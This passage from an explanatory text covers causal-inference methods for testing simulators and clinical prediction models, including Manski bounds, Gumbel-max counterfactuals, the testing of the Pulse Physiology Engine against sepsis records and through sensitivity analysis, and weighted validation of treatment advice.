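Cornish and colleagues prove in general that if people sometimes took actions other than the sequence a, even infinitely many records do not by themselves determine what would happen if everyone took a. The unseen outcomes could always be different without changing the data, so no method can certify a simulator from such records without a further assumption.

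Sometimes there are good grounds for assuming that no hidden factor influenced both the action and the outcome. In a randomised trial, chance determines who gets which treatment. In some simple mechanical systems, the recorded history and the action completely determine what happens next, so no hidden factor can affect the outcome. If a robot's program chooses actions only from sensor readings that it also logs, nothing unrecorded can have influenced the choice. This doesn't hold for logs from a robot under human control, because the operator may respond to a wet patch that the camera misses.

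Even a sound certificate would apply only to the process that produced the data. If patients or machines change between testing and use, a simulator that was correct may no longer be correct.

### What records can still rule out

The economist Charles Manski showed in 1990 how much one can learn from records without assuming anything about why people chose their actions. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, with severity unrecorded, the question is how many would have died if all of them had received the drug.

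We know that 170 of the 500 treated patients died. We do not know what the drug would have done to the other 500, so between none and all of them might have died with it. The total is therefore between 170 and 670 deaths, or 17% to 67%. In general,

P(treated and died) ≤ P(death if all were treated) ≤ P(treated and died) + P(not treated).

The width of this range is one minus the share of patients who received the treatment, which here is 50%.

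A simulator that predicts that 10% of the 1,000 patients would die if they all took the drug must be wrong, because 170 of them have already died after taking it. But a simulator can be consistent with the records and still be badly wrong. The records do not rule out a simulator that predicts 60%, or the one that repeats the misleading 34%, although the true figure is 25%.

The same calculation for giving the drug to no one yields a range of 13% to 63%. Subtracting one range from the other shows that the drug could prevent as many as 46 deaths per 100 patients or cause as many as 54. When the treatment and outcome each have two possible values, the range of possible effects is always 100 points wide and always includes zero, so without further assumptions we cannot determine from the records whether the drug saves lives.

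Cornish and colleagues prove that the unseen outcomes could always put the true value at either end of the range and still fit the records, so better analysis of the same data would not narrow the bounds. But recording more about the patients can help. If the hospital records severity, the death rate for severe patients on the drug must be between 32% and 52%, because 80% of them received it. For mild patients, of whom only 20% received it, the range is 2% to 82%. The records now rule out a simulator that predicts a 60% death rate for severe patients on the drug. This kind of test can find errors in groups where most people received the same treatment.

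### What a perfect trial leaves open

Randomisation removes confounding, so a large enough trial can show what a drug does to a population, but it may not show what the drug did to any one patient. Suppose 50% of patients recover with a drug and 50% recover without it. The drug may affect nobody, with half of the patients recovering whatever they take. Or half may recover only with the drug and the other half only without it, so that it helps half and harms half. The trial results would be the same in either case.

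If half of patients recover with a drug and half recover without it, a simulator could assume either that the drug affects nobody or that it helps half of patients and harms the other half. Both simulators would be interventionally correct, because they would predict the right recovery rate with and without the drug. But they would disagree about whether a treated patient who failed to recover would have recovered without the drug. The first simulator would predict that the patient would not have, and the second that the patient would.

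*Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) bounds the share of patients who benefit from a drug, that is, those who would recover with it but not without it. From trial results alone, this share is at least the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it, or zero if that is negative. It is at most the smaller of two rates: recovery with the drug and non-recovery without it. If 50% of patients recover with the drug and 50% recover without it, anywhere from none to half of them could benefit.

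They also show that confounded records can add information to a trial. In their invented example, 49% of men recover with a drug and 21% without it, and the results for women are nearly the same. Based on the trial alone, the drug could therefore benefit 28% to 49% of each sex and harm 0% to 21%. Outside the trial, people choose whether to take the drug, and 70% of each sex do.

- Among men, 70% recover whether or not they choose the drug. Only 21% of men would recover without it, so at least 70 − 21 = 49% must have recovered because of it. No more than 49% can recover with the drug, so exactly 49% benefit. The average improvement is only 28 points, which means that the drug harms 21%.
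- Among women, 27% of those who choose the drug recover, as do 70% of those who avoid it. A woman who benefits must either have taken the drug and recovered or avoided it and died. These groups make up 19% and 9% of women, so at most 28% benefit. The trial shows that at least 28% do, so the drug harms none.

This reasoning requires that the trial and the survey cover the same population and that people respond to the drug in the same way whether they choose it or a researcher assigns it. Dawid and Senn (2023) argue in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* that the necessary conditions will almost never hold in practice.

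They also call using these quantities to choose treatments "dangerously misguided". If all the men get the drug, 49% recover instead of 21%, and no other rule based on the same information would save more. Mueller and Pearl consider a 21% chance of dying because of the drug a serious concern for a man deciding whether to take it. Part of the disagreement is about values. If a death the drug causes is exactly as bad as one it fails to prevent, only the difference between benefit and harm matters, and the trial provides that. An interventionally correct simulator would then be enough to choose the treatment.

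If harm counts for more, the individual effects matter, and the data may not determine them. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) applies a harm-averse rule to a trial with the same recovery rates. The bounds leave the decision open, but assuming a version of monotonicity settles it. In its usual form, monotonicity means that a treatment that helps on average harms nobody.

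### Gumbel-max as an added assumption

Software that reviews past cases often needs a single answer for each patient. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) wanted to find patients whose outcome would probably have been different under a proposed treatment policy, so that doctors could check their charts. This requires strict counterfactuals, and they knew of no existing assumption that would allow these to be inferred for outcomes with more than two possible values.

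Suppose a patient could be in one of four states the next morning. The patient received dose A and ended up in state 2, and we want to know what would have happened with dose B. One possible mechanism draws a hidden number between 0 and 1. Each state occupies a segment of that interval, with a length equal to the state's probability, and the segments sit side by side. The patient ends up in the state whose segment contains the number.

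If the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, state 2 covers the stretch from 0.25 to 0.5 under dose A, and state 3 covers exactly that stretch under dose B. A patient who was in state 2 under dose A would therefore have been in state 3 under dose B. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, the same patient would have been in state 4. The order does not affect the probabilities under either dose, so no trial could reveal which order is correct.

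The Gumbel-max model uses a different mechanism. Each state j receives a random bonus g_j, drawn independently from a bell-like but lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution, and the state that occurs is the one with the largest value of

log p_j + g_j,

where p_j is the state's probability under the chosen dose. To answer a question about a past case, one draws bonuses that are consistent with the state that occurred, keeps them fixed, and replaces the probabilities with those for the other dose. These are the abduction, action and prediction steps from the pushed-box example. For the patient in state 2, the three mechanisms give these answers:

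| State | Chance with dose A | Chance with dose B | Answer with order 1, 2, 3, 4 | Answer with order 1, 2, 4, 3 | Answer with Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| 3 | 30% | 25% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 20% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 23% |

Gumbel-max excludes state 3 because it satisfies a condition that Oberst and Sontag call counterfactual stability. Under this condition, changing the action can replace the state that occurred with another only if the change multiplies the other state's probability by a larger factor. Changing to dose B leaves the probability of state 2 the same and makes state 3 less likely, so it would be strange if the change moved the patient from state 2 to state 3. The condition is plausible, but Oberst and Sontag stress that data cannot distinguish Gumbel-max from other mechanisms with the same probabilities.

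When there are only two treatments and two outcomes, counterfactual stability implies monotonicity. A Gumbel-max model of Mueller and Pearl's trial would therefore imply that the drug harms nobody, which is true of the women in their example but not the men. The error can't be detected from the trial alone, but it can be detected using records of men who chose their own treatment. If the drug harmed no man, the recovery rate could never exceed the 49% seen when every man takes it, yet 70% of men recovered when they chose for themselves.

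Another option is to report the whole range of answers. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) derives bounds that cover every causal model consistent with the known probabilities, counterfactual stability and one further condition, which rules out some odd results that Gumbel-max allows. In one small example, Gumbel-max raised the probability of a state from 60% to 65% after an observation in which that state could have occurred but did not.

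The bounds averaged 8 percentage points wide in a simulated grid with fairly predictable movements, 55 in a noisier version, and 14 in a simulation of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The more random the process, the less we can infer from its probabilities about a particular case. Lally and colleagues assumed that those probabilities were known exactly. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) extends the bounds to probabilities estimated from limited data. In one example, a different dose at one step would have prevented a sepsis patient's bad outcome according to the best estimate, but not according to other estimates that the data also support.

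Neither Gumbel-max nor the bounds can correct a model that leaves out an important cause. Oberst and Sontag showed this by hiding glucose and diabetes from a model trained on 1,000 simulated sepsis patients. The resulting policy looked better than the simulated doctors' policy in standard evaluations but was worse. Ten percent of the patients died but, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the new policy. One of these predictions was unreliable but led Oberst and Sontag to the flaw. The patient's full chart showed that the policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low. The model had learned that patients usually went home when treatment stopped and their other three vital signs were normal.

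### Running the missing experiment

A robotics team can often replace these assumptions with an experiment. In the earlier mug example, the team can grip the mug many times by the handle and by the rim, in random order, to estimate how often each grip works from that starting position. Comparing these rates with the simulator's predictions directly tests interventional correctness, at least for that mug and position.

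Repeats match only approximately, because the gripper pads wear and a soft object may not return to its original shape. Engineers also can't repeat every experiment freely. For example, they would not crash a car into pedestrians to check a simulated collision.

Doctors cannot treat a patient twice from the same state, so a trial compares groups of similar patients. This is enough to test a simulator's predictions for those groups, but not its predictions of what would have happened to a particular patient under a different treatment.

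The data for both kinds of system can lack support, meaning they contain no relevant examples of some action in some state. If doctors had never given the drug to mildly ill patients, Manski's bounds for that group would run from 0% to 100%. An assumption of no unmeasured confounding would not help, because there would be no death rate to use in the calculation. Dawid and Senn therefore list a separate condition, positivity, which requires every relevant type of patient to have some chance of receiving each treatment.

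Logs can be free of confounding without having good support. If a robot program always chooses the same grip in the same situation, its logs are unconfounded but contain nothing about the other grips in that situation. To learn about those, the developers have to make the robot try them, for example by having it choose some grips at random.

Support is much harder to achieve for sequences of actions than for single actions. Cornish and colleagues grouped the doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs in intensive care records into 25 combinations per hour. Over four hours, this allows 25⁴ = 390,625 different sequences, but they had records for only 11,677 patients. Even if every patient had received a different sequence, the data would cover less than 3% of the possibilities. Statistical methods that reweight old records to evaluate a new policy have a related problem. Taufiq explains that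 the weights become extreme when the new policy differs greatly from the old one.

A simulator will still produce an answer for actions its data don't cover. The answer may be good if it comes from well-tested equations, but the data can't be used to check it. Developers can instead keep the system from choosing such actions. Oberst and Sontag set up their model so that any action missing from the data for a given state would kill the patient, and confirmed that the resulting policy never chose one. This doesn't show what the missing actions would do, and some of them might be better than anything in the records. A robotics team can test unusual movements at low speed in an enclosure, but a hospital can test an untried dose only by giving it to patients, and it needs some evidence that the dose is safe first.

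## Testing a simulator of the human body for errors

Hospital records can show that a simulator is wrong, though they can't certify it. Developers can also find errors without patient data by running a simulator under many settings and checking how it behaves. Researchers have used both methods on the Pulse Physiology Engine, a free, open-source program that simulates an adult's circulation, breathing, blood chemistry and response to drugs.

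### How Pulse works and what people use it for

*An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (Nanini, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2026) explains that Pulse models the body as connected electrical circuits. Blood vessels resist flow like resistors and stretch to store blood as capacitors store charge. Pulse treats the heart as a capacitor whose capacitance changes during each beat, and the breathing muscles as a varying source of pressure. It recalculates the whole network every 20 milliseconds of simulated time.

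The design is fast but coarse, with only five compartments for the lungs and airways. To simulate acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), in which inflamed lungs fill with fluid, the user chooses a severity between 0 and 1. This number determines the resistance of the airways, the stiffness of the lungs, the area available for gas exchange and how much blood bypasses the working lung, so a user can't make the lungs stiffer without changing the other properties too.

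Pulse began in 2017 as an offshoot of BioGears, a simulator funded by the US Department of Defense, and the software company Kitware now maintains it. Teachers use it in medical training. Researchers have used it to study what happens when two patients share a ventilator, and to generate training data for programs that control ventilators. Its documentation describes it as "not necessarily for high fidelity predictive purposes". Errors that hardly affect teaching could therefore be serious if a program relied on Pulse to recommend treatment.

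Pulse is also deterministic, so identical inputs always produce identical results. Strictly speaking, it therefore cannot be interventionally correct for real patients, because it returns a single outcome instead of a distribution of outcomes. It is more useful to test whether its averages are right, and for which measurements and patients they are wrong.

### Comparing Pulse with sepsis patients

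Cornish and colleagues looked for such errors using MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive care records from a Boston hospital for 2001 to 2012. They extracted the first four hours of care for 11,677 patients with sepsis, along with the hourly doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The test has six steps:

1. Choose a case. Each case combines a measurement, such as blood chloride, with an hour, a sequence of treatments up to that hour and a group of patients. The groups depend on sex, age and whether the measurement was above or below its median at each hour. Cornish and colleagues used 583 patients to choose the cases and the other 11,094 to test them, so the same patients could not both suggest an error and confirm it.
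2. Use the real patients to calculate the lowest and highest averages that the whole group could have had under that treatment. Patients who received the full sequence contribute their actual measurement. The others contribute a floor value to the lowest average and a ceiling value to the highest.
3. Simulate the treatment in Pulse, starting each run with a real patient's age, sex, weight, heart rate, blood pressure and breathing rate. Keep the runs whose results fit the group.
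4. State two hypotheses that must hold if the simulator is correct: its average is no lower than the lowest possible average, and no higher than the highest.
5. Allow for chance, since both the real and the simulated averages come from limited samples.
6. Correct for the number of hypotheses.

The floor and ceiling in step 2 are the 20th and 80th percentiles of the measurement among similar patients in the set of 583. Cornish and colleagues moved any value outside this range to the nearer end, in both the real and the simulated data. The test therefore compares averages of the adjusted values and is a weak check on extreme values.

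For step 5, they used Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to any independent values between a floor and a ceiling, whatever their distribution. With n values, the chance that the observed average is too high by more than

(ceiling − floor) × √( ln(2/α) / 2n )

is at most α/2, and the same holds for an average that is too low.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has 400 real patients and that chloride values range from 100 to 110. The 60% of patients who received the treatment averaged 107. The lowest possible average for the whole group is then 0.6 × 107 + 0.4 × 100 = 104.2. Pulse gives an average of 101 over 400 runs. With α = 0.05, the margin for each average is 0.68, so the lowest possible average is at least 103.5 and Pulse's average is at most 101.7. These ranges don't overlap, so we reject the hypothesis.

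Testing over a thousand hypotheses this way could produce dozens of false alarms, so Cornish and colleagues applied Holm's method, which tests the hypotheses in order, starting with the one that has the strongest evidence against it. With 1,442 hypotheses, the first is tested at α = 0.05/1,442, the second at 0.05/1,441, and so on until one can't be rejected. This keeps the chance of any false rejection at 5% or less. In the chloride example, the stricter first test widens the margins to 1.17, which is still narrow enough to reject the hypothesis.

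### What the test found

Pulse produced 26,115 simulated patient histories for the comparison. Nine measurements had at least one rejection:

| Measurement | Hypotheses tested | Rejected | Rejected using Manski's bounds, out of 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chloride | 94 | 24 | 1 |
| Sodium | 94 | 21 | 9 |
| Potassium | 94 | 13 | 0 |
| Skin temperature | 86 | 10 | 9 |
| Calcium | 88 | 5 | 0 |
| Glucose | 96 | 5 | 1 |
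| Arterial carbon dioxide pressure | 70 | 3 | 0 |
| Bicarbonate | 90 | 2 | 1 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 154 | 2 | 0 |

There were no rejections for heart rate (162 hypotheses), breathing rate (172), diastolic pressure (72), mean arterial pressure (92), arterial oxygen pressure (78) or arterial pH (80). In total, 85 of 1,522 hypotheses were rejected. The paper's text gives slightly different totals, with 1,442 hypotheses and ten rejected measurements.

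Pulse consistently underestimated chloride and skin temperature and overestimated sodium and glucose, which could help its developers find the source of the errors.

The simulator's starting values, rather than its response to treatment, could have caused the rejections. Version 4 of Pulse, which Cornish and colleagues used, doesn't let users set a patient's initial blood chemistry or skin temperature, so it starts these at default values. All but two of the 85 rejections concern measurements that started at these defaults. A simulated patient could respond correctly to fluids and still have the wrong chloride level because its starting level was wrong. Either error makes the output unsafe to rely on, but they need different repairs. Developers could tell them apart by applying the same test to the change in chloride from one hour to another.

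One of the bicarbonate results shows why the test can disagree with a simple comparison of averages. Cornish and colleagues plotted two cases. In one, Pulse's average was close to that of the real patients who received the same treatment, but the test refuted Pulse at the first hour because its average was above the highest possible average. In the other, the real and simulated averages were further apart, and the test found no error.

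The bounds are narrow when most of the group received the treatment, as with the severely ill patients in the earlier drug example, so even a small gap can refute a simulator. If few patients received the treatment, a larger gap may still be consistent with the records.

The same effect explains why Cornish and colleagues found fewer errors with Manski's original bounds, 22 among 690 hypotheses. For this comparison, they put all patients in a single group. Few patients receive any particular four-hour sequence of treatments, so the bounds are wide. A sequence may be much more common among patients whose measurements follow a similar course, so for the new bounds they group patients by their measurements during treatment as well as at the start. If a patient's treatment departs from the sequence, only the measurements before the departure have to fit the group, because later ones no longer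 show the effect of that sequence.

### What a non-rejection leaves open

Pulse may still simulate heart rate incorrectly, even though the tests produced no rejections for heart rate. The bounds may have been too wide or the group too small to reveal an error, or the error may have been confined to extreme values. Cornish and colleagues also tested only combinations of treatment and patient group that occurred among the 583 patients they set aside, so they did not test any treatment that none of those patients received.

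The number of rejections also depends on the method of allowing for chance. Cornish and colleagues repeated the analysis with the bootstrap, which estimates the margins by repeatedly resampling the data and gives narrower margins that are only approximately valid. Total rejections rose from 85 to 281, and those for breathing rate rose from 0 to 12. For chloride, 47 of the 94 hypotheses were rejected. Since each case has two hypotheses and a simulator cannot be both too low and too high, Pulse failed in every chloride case.

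### Running Pulse across its settings

Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input of a simulator affects each output, and it requires no patient data. According to Nanini and colleagues, Pulse's maintainers had never carried out a formal sensitivity analysis. Nanini's team, based at children's hospitals in Montreal and Nancy, therefore did one for Pulse's simulation of patients on ventilators.

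The tests varied seven inputs: heart rate, systolic and diastolic blood pressure, breathing rate, tidal volume (the amount of air per breath), the fraction of oxygen in that air, and the pressure the ventilator maintains between breaths. They used four severity settings, from healthy lungs to severe ARDS, and two 18-year-old bodies, a 67.3 kg man and a 56.2 kg woman. Each of the eight combinations had 160 runs, for a total of 1,280.

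The runs followed a plan called the Morris method. Starting from a random point, the researchers changed one input at a time by two-thirds of its range until they had changed all seven, and they repeated this from 20 starting points. The effect of one step is

change in output ÷ size of step as a fraction of the input's range.

If raising the oxygen fraction by one step increases the oxygen pressure in arterial blood by 200 mmHg, the effect is 200 ÷ ⅔ = 300. An input's importance is the average size of its effects over all starting points. Equal effects, such as 300, 300 and 300, suggest that the input acts the same way everywhere, while a spread such as 500, 300 and 100 suggests that its influence depends on its own level or on the other inputs.

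In a typical case, the three most important inputs accounted for 93% of an output's total sensitivity. Systolic pressure had the greatest effect on mean arterial pressure in all eight combinations, and the oxygen fraction had the greatest effect on arterial oxygen in mild and moderate ARDS. A user can therefore see which inputs need accurate measurement. But an input's effect in Pulse may be stronger or weaker than its effect in a patient, and the analysis can't show which.

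### Four warning flags

Nanini and colleagues also checked every run automatically for four kinds of problem:

| Flag | Meaning | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Clamped | Pulse's setup log shows that it rejected an input | 0 |
| Diverged | The calculation failed and left no usable output | 20 |
| Implausible | An average was outside limits set in advance, such as an arterial oxygen pressure above 600 mmHg | 126 |
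| Not at steady state | An output was still drifting, varied too much or was stuck at a limit | 530 |

Of the 1,280 runs, 663 had no flag. The number of runs without a flag ranged from 42 out of 160 for the healthy woman to 144 out of 160 for the man with moderate ARDS. Some runs were flagged because blood oxygen saturation stayed at 100%, which is normal for a healthy person receiving extra oxygen, so a flag doesn't always mean that the run was wrong.

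The flags also leave gaps in the sensitivity results, because Nanini and colleagues calculated an effect only when the runs before and after a step were both free of flags. For healthy lungs, this rule excluded every step in the oxygen fraction. When they allowed runs that had not reached a steady state, the oxygen fraction was the most important influence on arterial oxygen, which a user who saw only the original results could have missed.

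The most common problem, and the main flag in 20.6% of runs, was a tidal volume that changed from breath to breath even though the ventilator was supposed to deliver a set volume. By default, the simulated patient's own breathing effort triggers assisted breaths. When Nanini and colleagues repeated 64 of the affected runs with a fixed pressure trigger instead, the typical variation in volume fell from 35% of the average to 1.6%, and 78% of the repeated runs met the 5% limit for a steady state.

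The variation may be partly realistic, since real patients also breathe out of step with ventilators. The fixed trigger makes the data tidier by removing much of this behaviour, but Nanini and colleagues warn against treating the setting as clinical advice. A real patient too weak to reach the trigger pressure would not get a breath when they tried to take one.

In healthy lungs on pure oxygen, arterial oxygen was often still rising when the 120-second recording ended, so the final reading was too low. Nanini and colleagues repeated 44 of these runs for 300 seconds, and the oxygen level settled in 40 of them, typically at 643 mmHg. The theoretical maximum is about 663 mmHg, so the 600 mmHg limit had flagged some reasonable results as implausible.

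Six of the 44 longer runs had a different fault. Arterial oxygen pressure rose above 700 mmHg, and in some runs it reached about 1,400, although total atmospheric pressure at sea level is only 760. Three of the six still passed the test for having settled, so a run can pass that test with a physically impossible reading.

All 20 failed calculations, or divergences, occurred with the male body, while Pulse was stabilising the patient and before the ventilator settings took effect. Pulse calculates blood volume from weight and set the man's at 4,803 ml. When Nanini and colleagues reduced this to 4,400 ml, all 20 runs finished, although eight were still flagged for another reason.

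The failures do not show that Pulse is more reliable for women. They came from only eight distinct sets of inputs, mostly at the extremes of their ranges. In a separate test with mid-range inputs and varying ARDS severity, 19 of 100 female runs and 14 of 100 male runs failed, all at severities between 0.879 and 0.946. Five of the six runs with impossible oxygen levels also used the female body. If a developer discarded failed runs and trained a program on the rest, the program could learn a difference between the sexes that came only from the simulator.

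### How the findings restrict the use of Pulse

Nanini and colleagues state that their atlas is not a validation, because they did not compare Pulse with measurements from patients. A run without flags can still give the wrong answer. If Pulse gave every patient a stable but incorrect chloride level, the atlas would not reveal it, because chloride is not one of its six outputs. The comparison with sepsis patients can find such errors, but not an unsteady tidal volume, because tidal volume was not among the measurements taken from the records.

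The two studies overlap very little. Of the 85 rejections, 80 concern measurements absent from the atlas. Both studies cover heart rate, mean arterial pressure, and arterial oxygen and carbon dioxide. Of these, only carbon dioxide had any rejections, and it had three. The treatments also differed, with fluids and vasopressors in one study and ventilator settings in the other. Neither study shows how ventilator settings affect blood chemistry.

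Suppose a hospital wanted to use Pulse to compare treatments. The findings would justify these restrictions:

| Finding | Restriction |
|---|---|
| Wrong averages for electrolytes, glucose and skin temperature in sepsis | Do not use these outputs to choose fluids or vasopressors for sepsis patients |
| No rejections for heart or breathing rate | Do not rely on these outputs without separate evidence that they are accurate |
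| Unsteady tidal volume with the default trigger | Use the fixed trigger, and draw no conclusions about how patients breathe against the ventilator |
| Arterial oxygen still rising at 120 seconds on pure oxygen | Record at least 300 seconds and reject physically impossible values |
| Failures at ARDS severities from 0.879 to 0.946 | Exclude this range |
| Failures concentrated in one body under some settings | Report failed runs by sex, and do not train on the remaining runs as if they were a fair sample |

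Pulse also rejects a starting systolic pressure below 90 or above 120 mmHg, so a user can't directly enter the low blood pressure of a patient in septic shock. The user has to add a condition that lowers the pressure, and would then need evidence that the simulated condition resembles the patient's.

All these restrictions depend on the software version, and the atlas covers version 4.3.1. Version 4.4.0, released on 30 September 2026, changed the lung, heart and nervous system models, so its users would have to repeat the tests before lifting a restriction or assuming that the list is complete.

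## Validating treatment advice against patient records and trials

A hospital that has checked a simulator for errors, as researchers did with Pulse, still needs to know whether treatment advice based on it would help patients. Developers usually start by giving the program details from past patients' records and scoring how well its predictions match what happened. But as the earlier drug example showed, a good score means only that the program predicts well as long as doctors keep prescribing as before, and the advice is meant to change what they prescribe.

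### Accurate predictions that give bad advice

An accurate risk score can mislead a doctor who uses it to compare treatments. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) gives several real examples. One is PREDICT, a model built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, which estimates the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Its inputs include whether the person takes medication for high blood pressure. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes the medication, the model gives a risk of 15%. If her doctor changes that input to "no", the risk falls to 11%. This does not mean she should stop taking the medication. People who take it often have a history of high blood pressure, which raises their risk and is not among the model's inputs.

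A model that leaves out treatment can still mislead treatment decisions. Researchers built a model of pneumonia deaths to identify low-risk patients who could safely stay home. It predicted a low risk for patients with asthma, probably because hospitals had treated them intensively. Sending them home based on that prediction would have taken away the care that kept their risk low.

Some developers use data only from patients who received the treatment. This was true of all 58 studies in a review of models for extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The stated main aim of 11 of the studies was to inform decisions about starting the treatment. But patients whose doctors decided against it may differ from those in the data in ways the models don't capture.

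### A harmful model whose accuracy improves

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a hospital can miss such errors even if it monitors a model's accuracy after introducing it. "Accuracy" here means discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients by risk. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen patient who did not, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

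Van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and continues to treat only the patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients who would benefit most.

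Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 patients of each kind and that radiotherapy doubles survival among those with fast-growing tumours from 20% to 40%:

| | Before: everyone treated | After: only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing (predicted survival 60%) | 60 of 100 survive | 60 of 100 survive |
| Fast-growing (predicted survival 40%) | 40 of 100 survive | 20 of 100 survive |
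| All patients | 100 of 200 survive | 80 of 200 survive |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Using the model has led to 20 additional deaths, yet its AUC has risen. The AUC increases with the gap between the two groups' outcomes, and withdrawing treatment from the group with the worse prognosis widened that gap.

Using a helpful model can lower its AUC. Suppose that 30 of 100 high-risk people and 10 of 100 low-risk people have heart attacks when nobody receives preventive treatment. A model identifies the high-risk group, doctors treat them, and their heart attacks fall to 15. The AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' heart attack rates are now closer. A hospital that kept only models whose AUC rose after they were put into use would keep the harmful cancer model and withdraw the useful heart model.

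In simulations with moderate treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues also found harmful models whose AUC increased by more than 0.1. Their results cover a simple setting with one yes-or-no patient feature, an unchanging mix of patients, and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one. In this setting, someone who knows the earlier policy and whether the outcome is desirable can tell from the change in AUC whether the model did harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave more complicated policies for future work.

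Calibration is a different kind of accuracy. A model is calibrated if, among patients with a predicted survival of 40%, 40% survive. The cancer model loses calibration because only 20% of the patients with fast-growing tumours now survive. The heart model would lose it too, because fewer high-risk people now have heart attacks. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model is calibrated both before and after its introduction only if it changes nobody's treatment or changes it only where treatment has no effect. A loss of calibration can therefore show that outcomes have changed, but the hospital has to check the outcomes themselves to learn whether they improved.

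### Weighting the records

Ordinary validation measures accuracy under the treatments that doctors chose. To evaluate treatment advice, we need to know how accurate the predictions would be if everyone received a given treatment, a. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, show how to estimate this from records. For an outcome such as death, which either happens or doesn't, one of their measures is the inverse-probability-weighted Brier score:

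Brier(a) = (1/n) × Σ [ 1(Aᵢ = a) / eₐ(Xᵢ) ] × (Yᵢ − pᵢ)².

The sum runs over all n patients in the test data, and a lower score is better. Yᵢ is 1 if patient i died and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the model's predicted probability of death under treatment a. The term 1(Aᵢ = a) is 1 if the patient received treatment a and 0 otherwise. Xᵢ is the patient's recorded characteristics, and eₐ(Xᵢ) is the probability that a patient with those characteristics receives treatment a. Without the weights in square brackets, the formula would be the ordinary Brier score, the average squared error of the predictions.

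In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the records now include severity. Doctors gave the drug to 80% of the severe patients, so each treated severe patient has a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. They gave it to 20% of the mild patients, so each treated mild patient has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5.

| Patients given the drug | Number | Weight | Patients represented | Deaths | Weighted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
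| Severe | 400 | 1.25 | 500 | 160 | 200 |
| Mild | 100 | 5 | 500 | 10 | 50 |
| All | 500 | | 1,000 | 170 | 250 |

The weighted death rate is 250 out of 1,000, or 25%, which matches the rate that would occur if everyone took the drug. The raw rate among treated patients is 34%.

The weights also change which simulator scores better. Without them, the simulator that predicts a 34% death rate has a better Brier score among the treated patients (0.224) than the correct simulator, which predicts 25% (0.233). With them, the correct simulator scores better, at 0.188 against 0.196.

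Weighting has a cost, because a few patients with large weights can dominate the result. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (400 × 1.25² + 100 × 5²) = 320.

The 500 treated patients therefore provide about as much information as 320 patients with equal weights. The more doctors favour one treatment for a type of patient, the fewer records exist for the alternative and the more weight each of those records gets.

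The method depends on four assumptions:

- Consistency: the recorded outcome is the one that treatment a, as defined, would have produced. This fails if one label in the records covers several different treatments.
- Conditional exchangeability: this is another name for the assumption of no unmeasured confounding.
- Positivity: every type of patient has some chance of receiving treatment a.
- A correct treatment model: the estimates of eₐ(X) are right.

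Van Egeraat, Keogh and van Geloven used *ipeval*, a software package for this kind of validation, to test two models on 10,000 simulated patients whose true risks they knew. The first model ignored confounding and would have advised everyone against a beneficial treatment, while the second corrected for confounding. In ordinary validation, the first model had the better (lower) Brier score, 0.197 compared with 0.208. After weighting, the second model scored better, with 0.194 compared with 0.208 for outcomes without treatment and 0.196 compared with 0.208 for outcomes with it.

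The two models had the same weighted AUC because the AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients, and both models rank them in the same order once everyone has the same treatment. A developer who reported only the AUC would have missed that one model had the direction of the treatment effect wrong.

### Two chances to be right

The weights are wrong if the estimated chances of treatment are wrong. A doubly robust estimator adds a second model, hₐ(X), which predicts the squared error for a patient with characteristics X under treatment a. The estimate is

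(1/n) × Σ { hₐ(Xᵢ) + [ 1(Aᵢ = a) / eₐ(Xᵢ) ] × [ (Yᵢ − pᵢ)² − hₐ(Xᵢ) ] }.

The formula starts with the second model's prediction for every patient, then corrects it using data from the patients who received treatment a. With enough data, the estimate is right if either the treatment model or the error model is right.

It is easier to see why with death rates than with squared errors. Suppose that we wrongly expect 30% of both severe and mild patients to die with the drug. Among the 400 treated severe patients, 160 died instead of the expected 120, an excess of 40. Among the 100 treated mild patients, 10 died instead of 30, a shortfall of 20. With the correct weights, the correction is

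(40 × 1.25 − 20 × 5) / 1,000 = −5 percentage points,

which brings the estimate from 30% to the correct 25%. Now suppose that the expected death rates are correct, 40% and 10%, but the weights are wrong. The expected and actual deaths match in both groups, so there is nothing to correct and the estimate is 25% whatever the weights are.

Double robustness gives no protection if both models are wrong. With an expected death rate of 30% for everyone and a weight of 2 for every treated patient, the estimate is 34%, the same misleading figure as in the raw records. Double robustness also does not correct for unmeasured confounding. If doctors withheld the drug from frail patients without recording their frailty, both models would lack that information.

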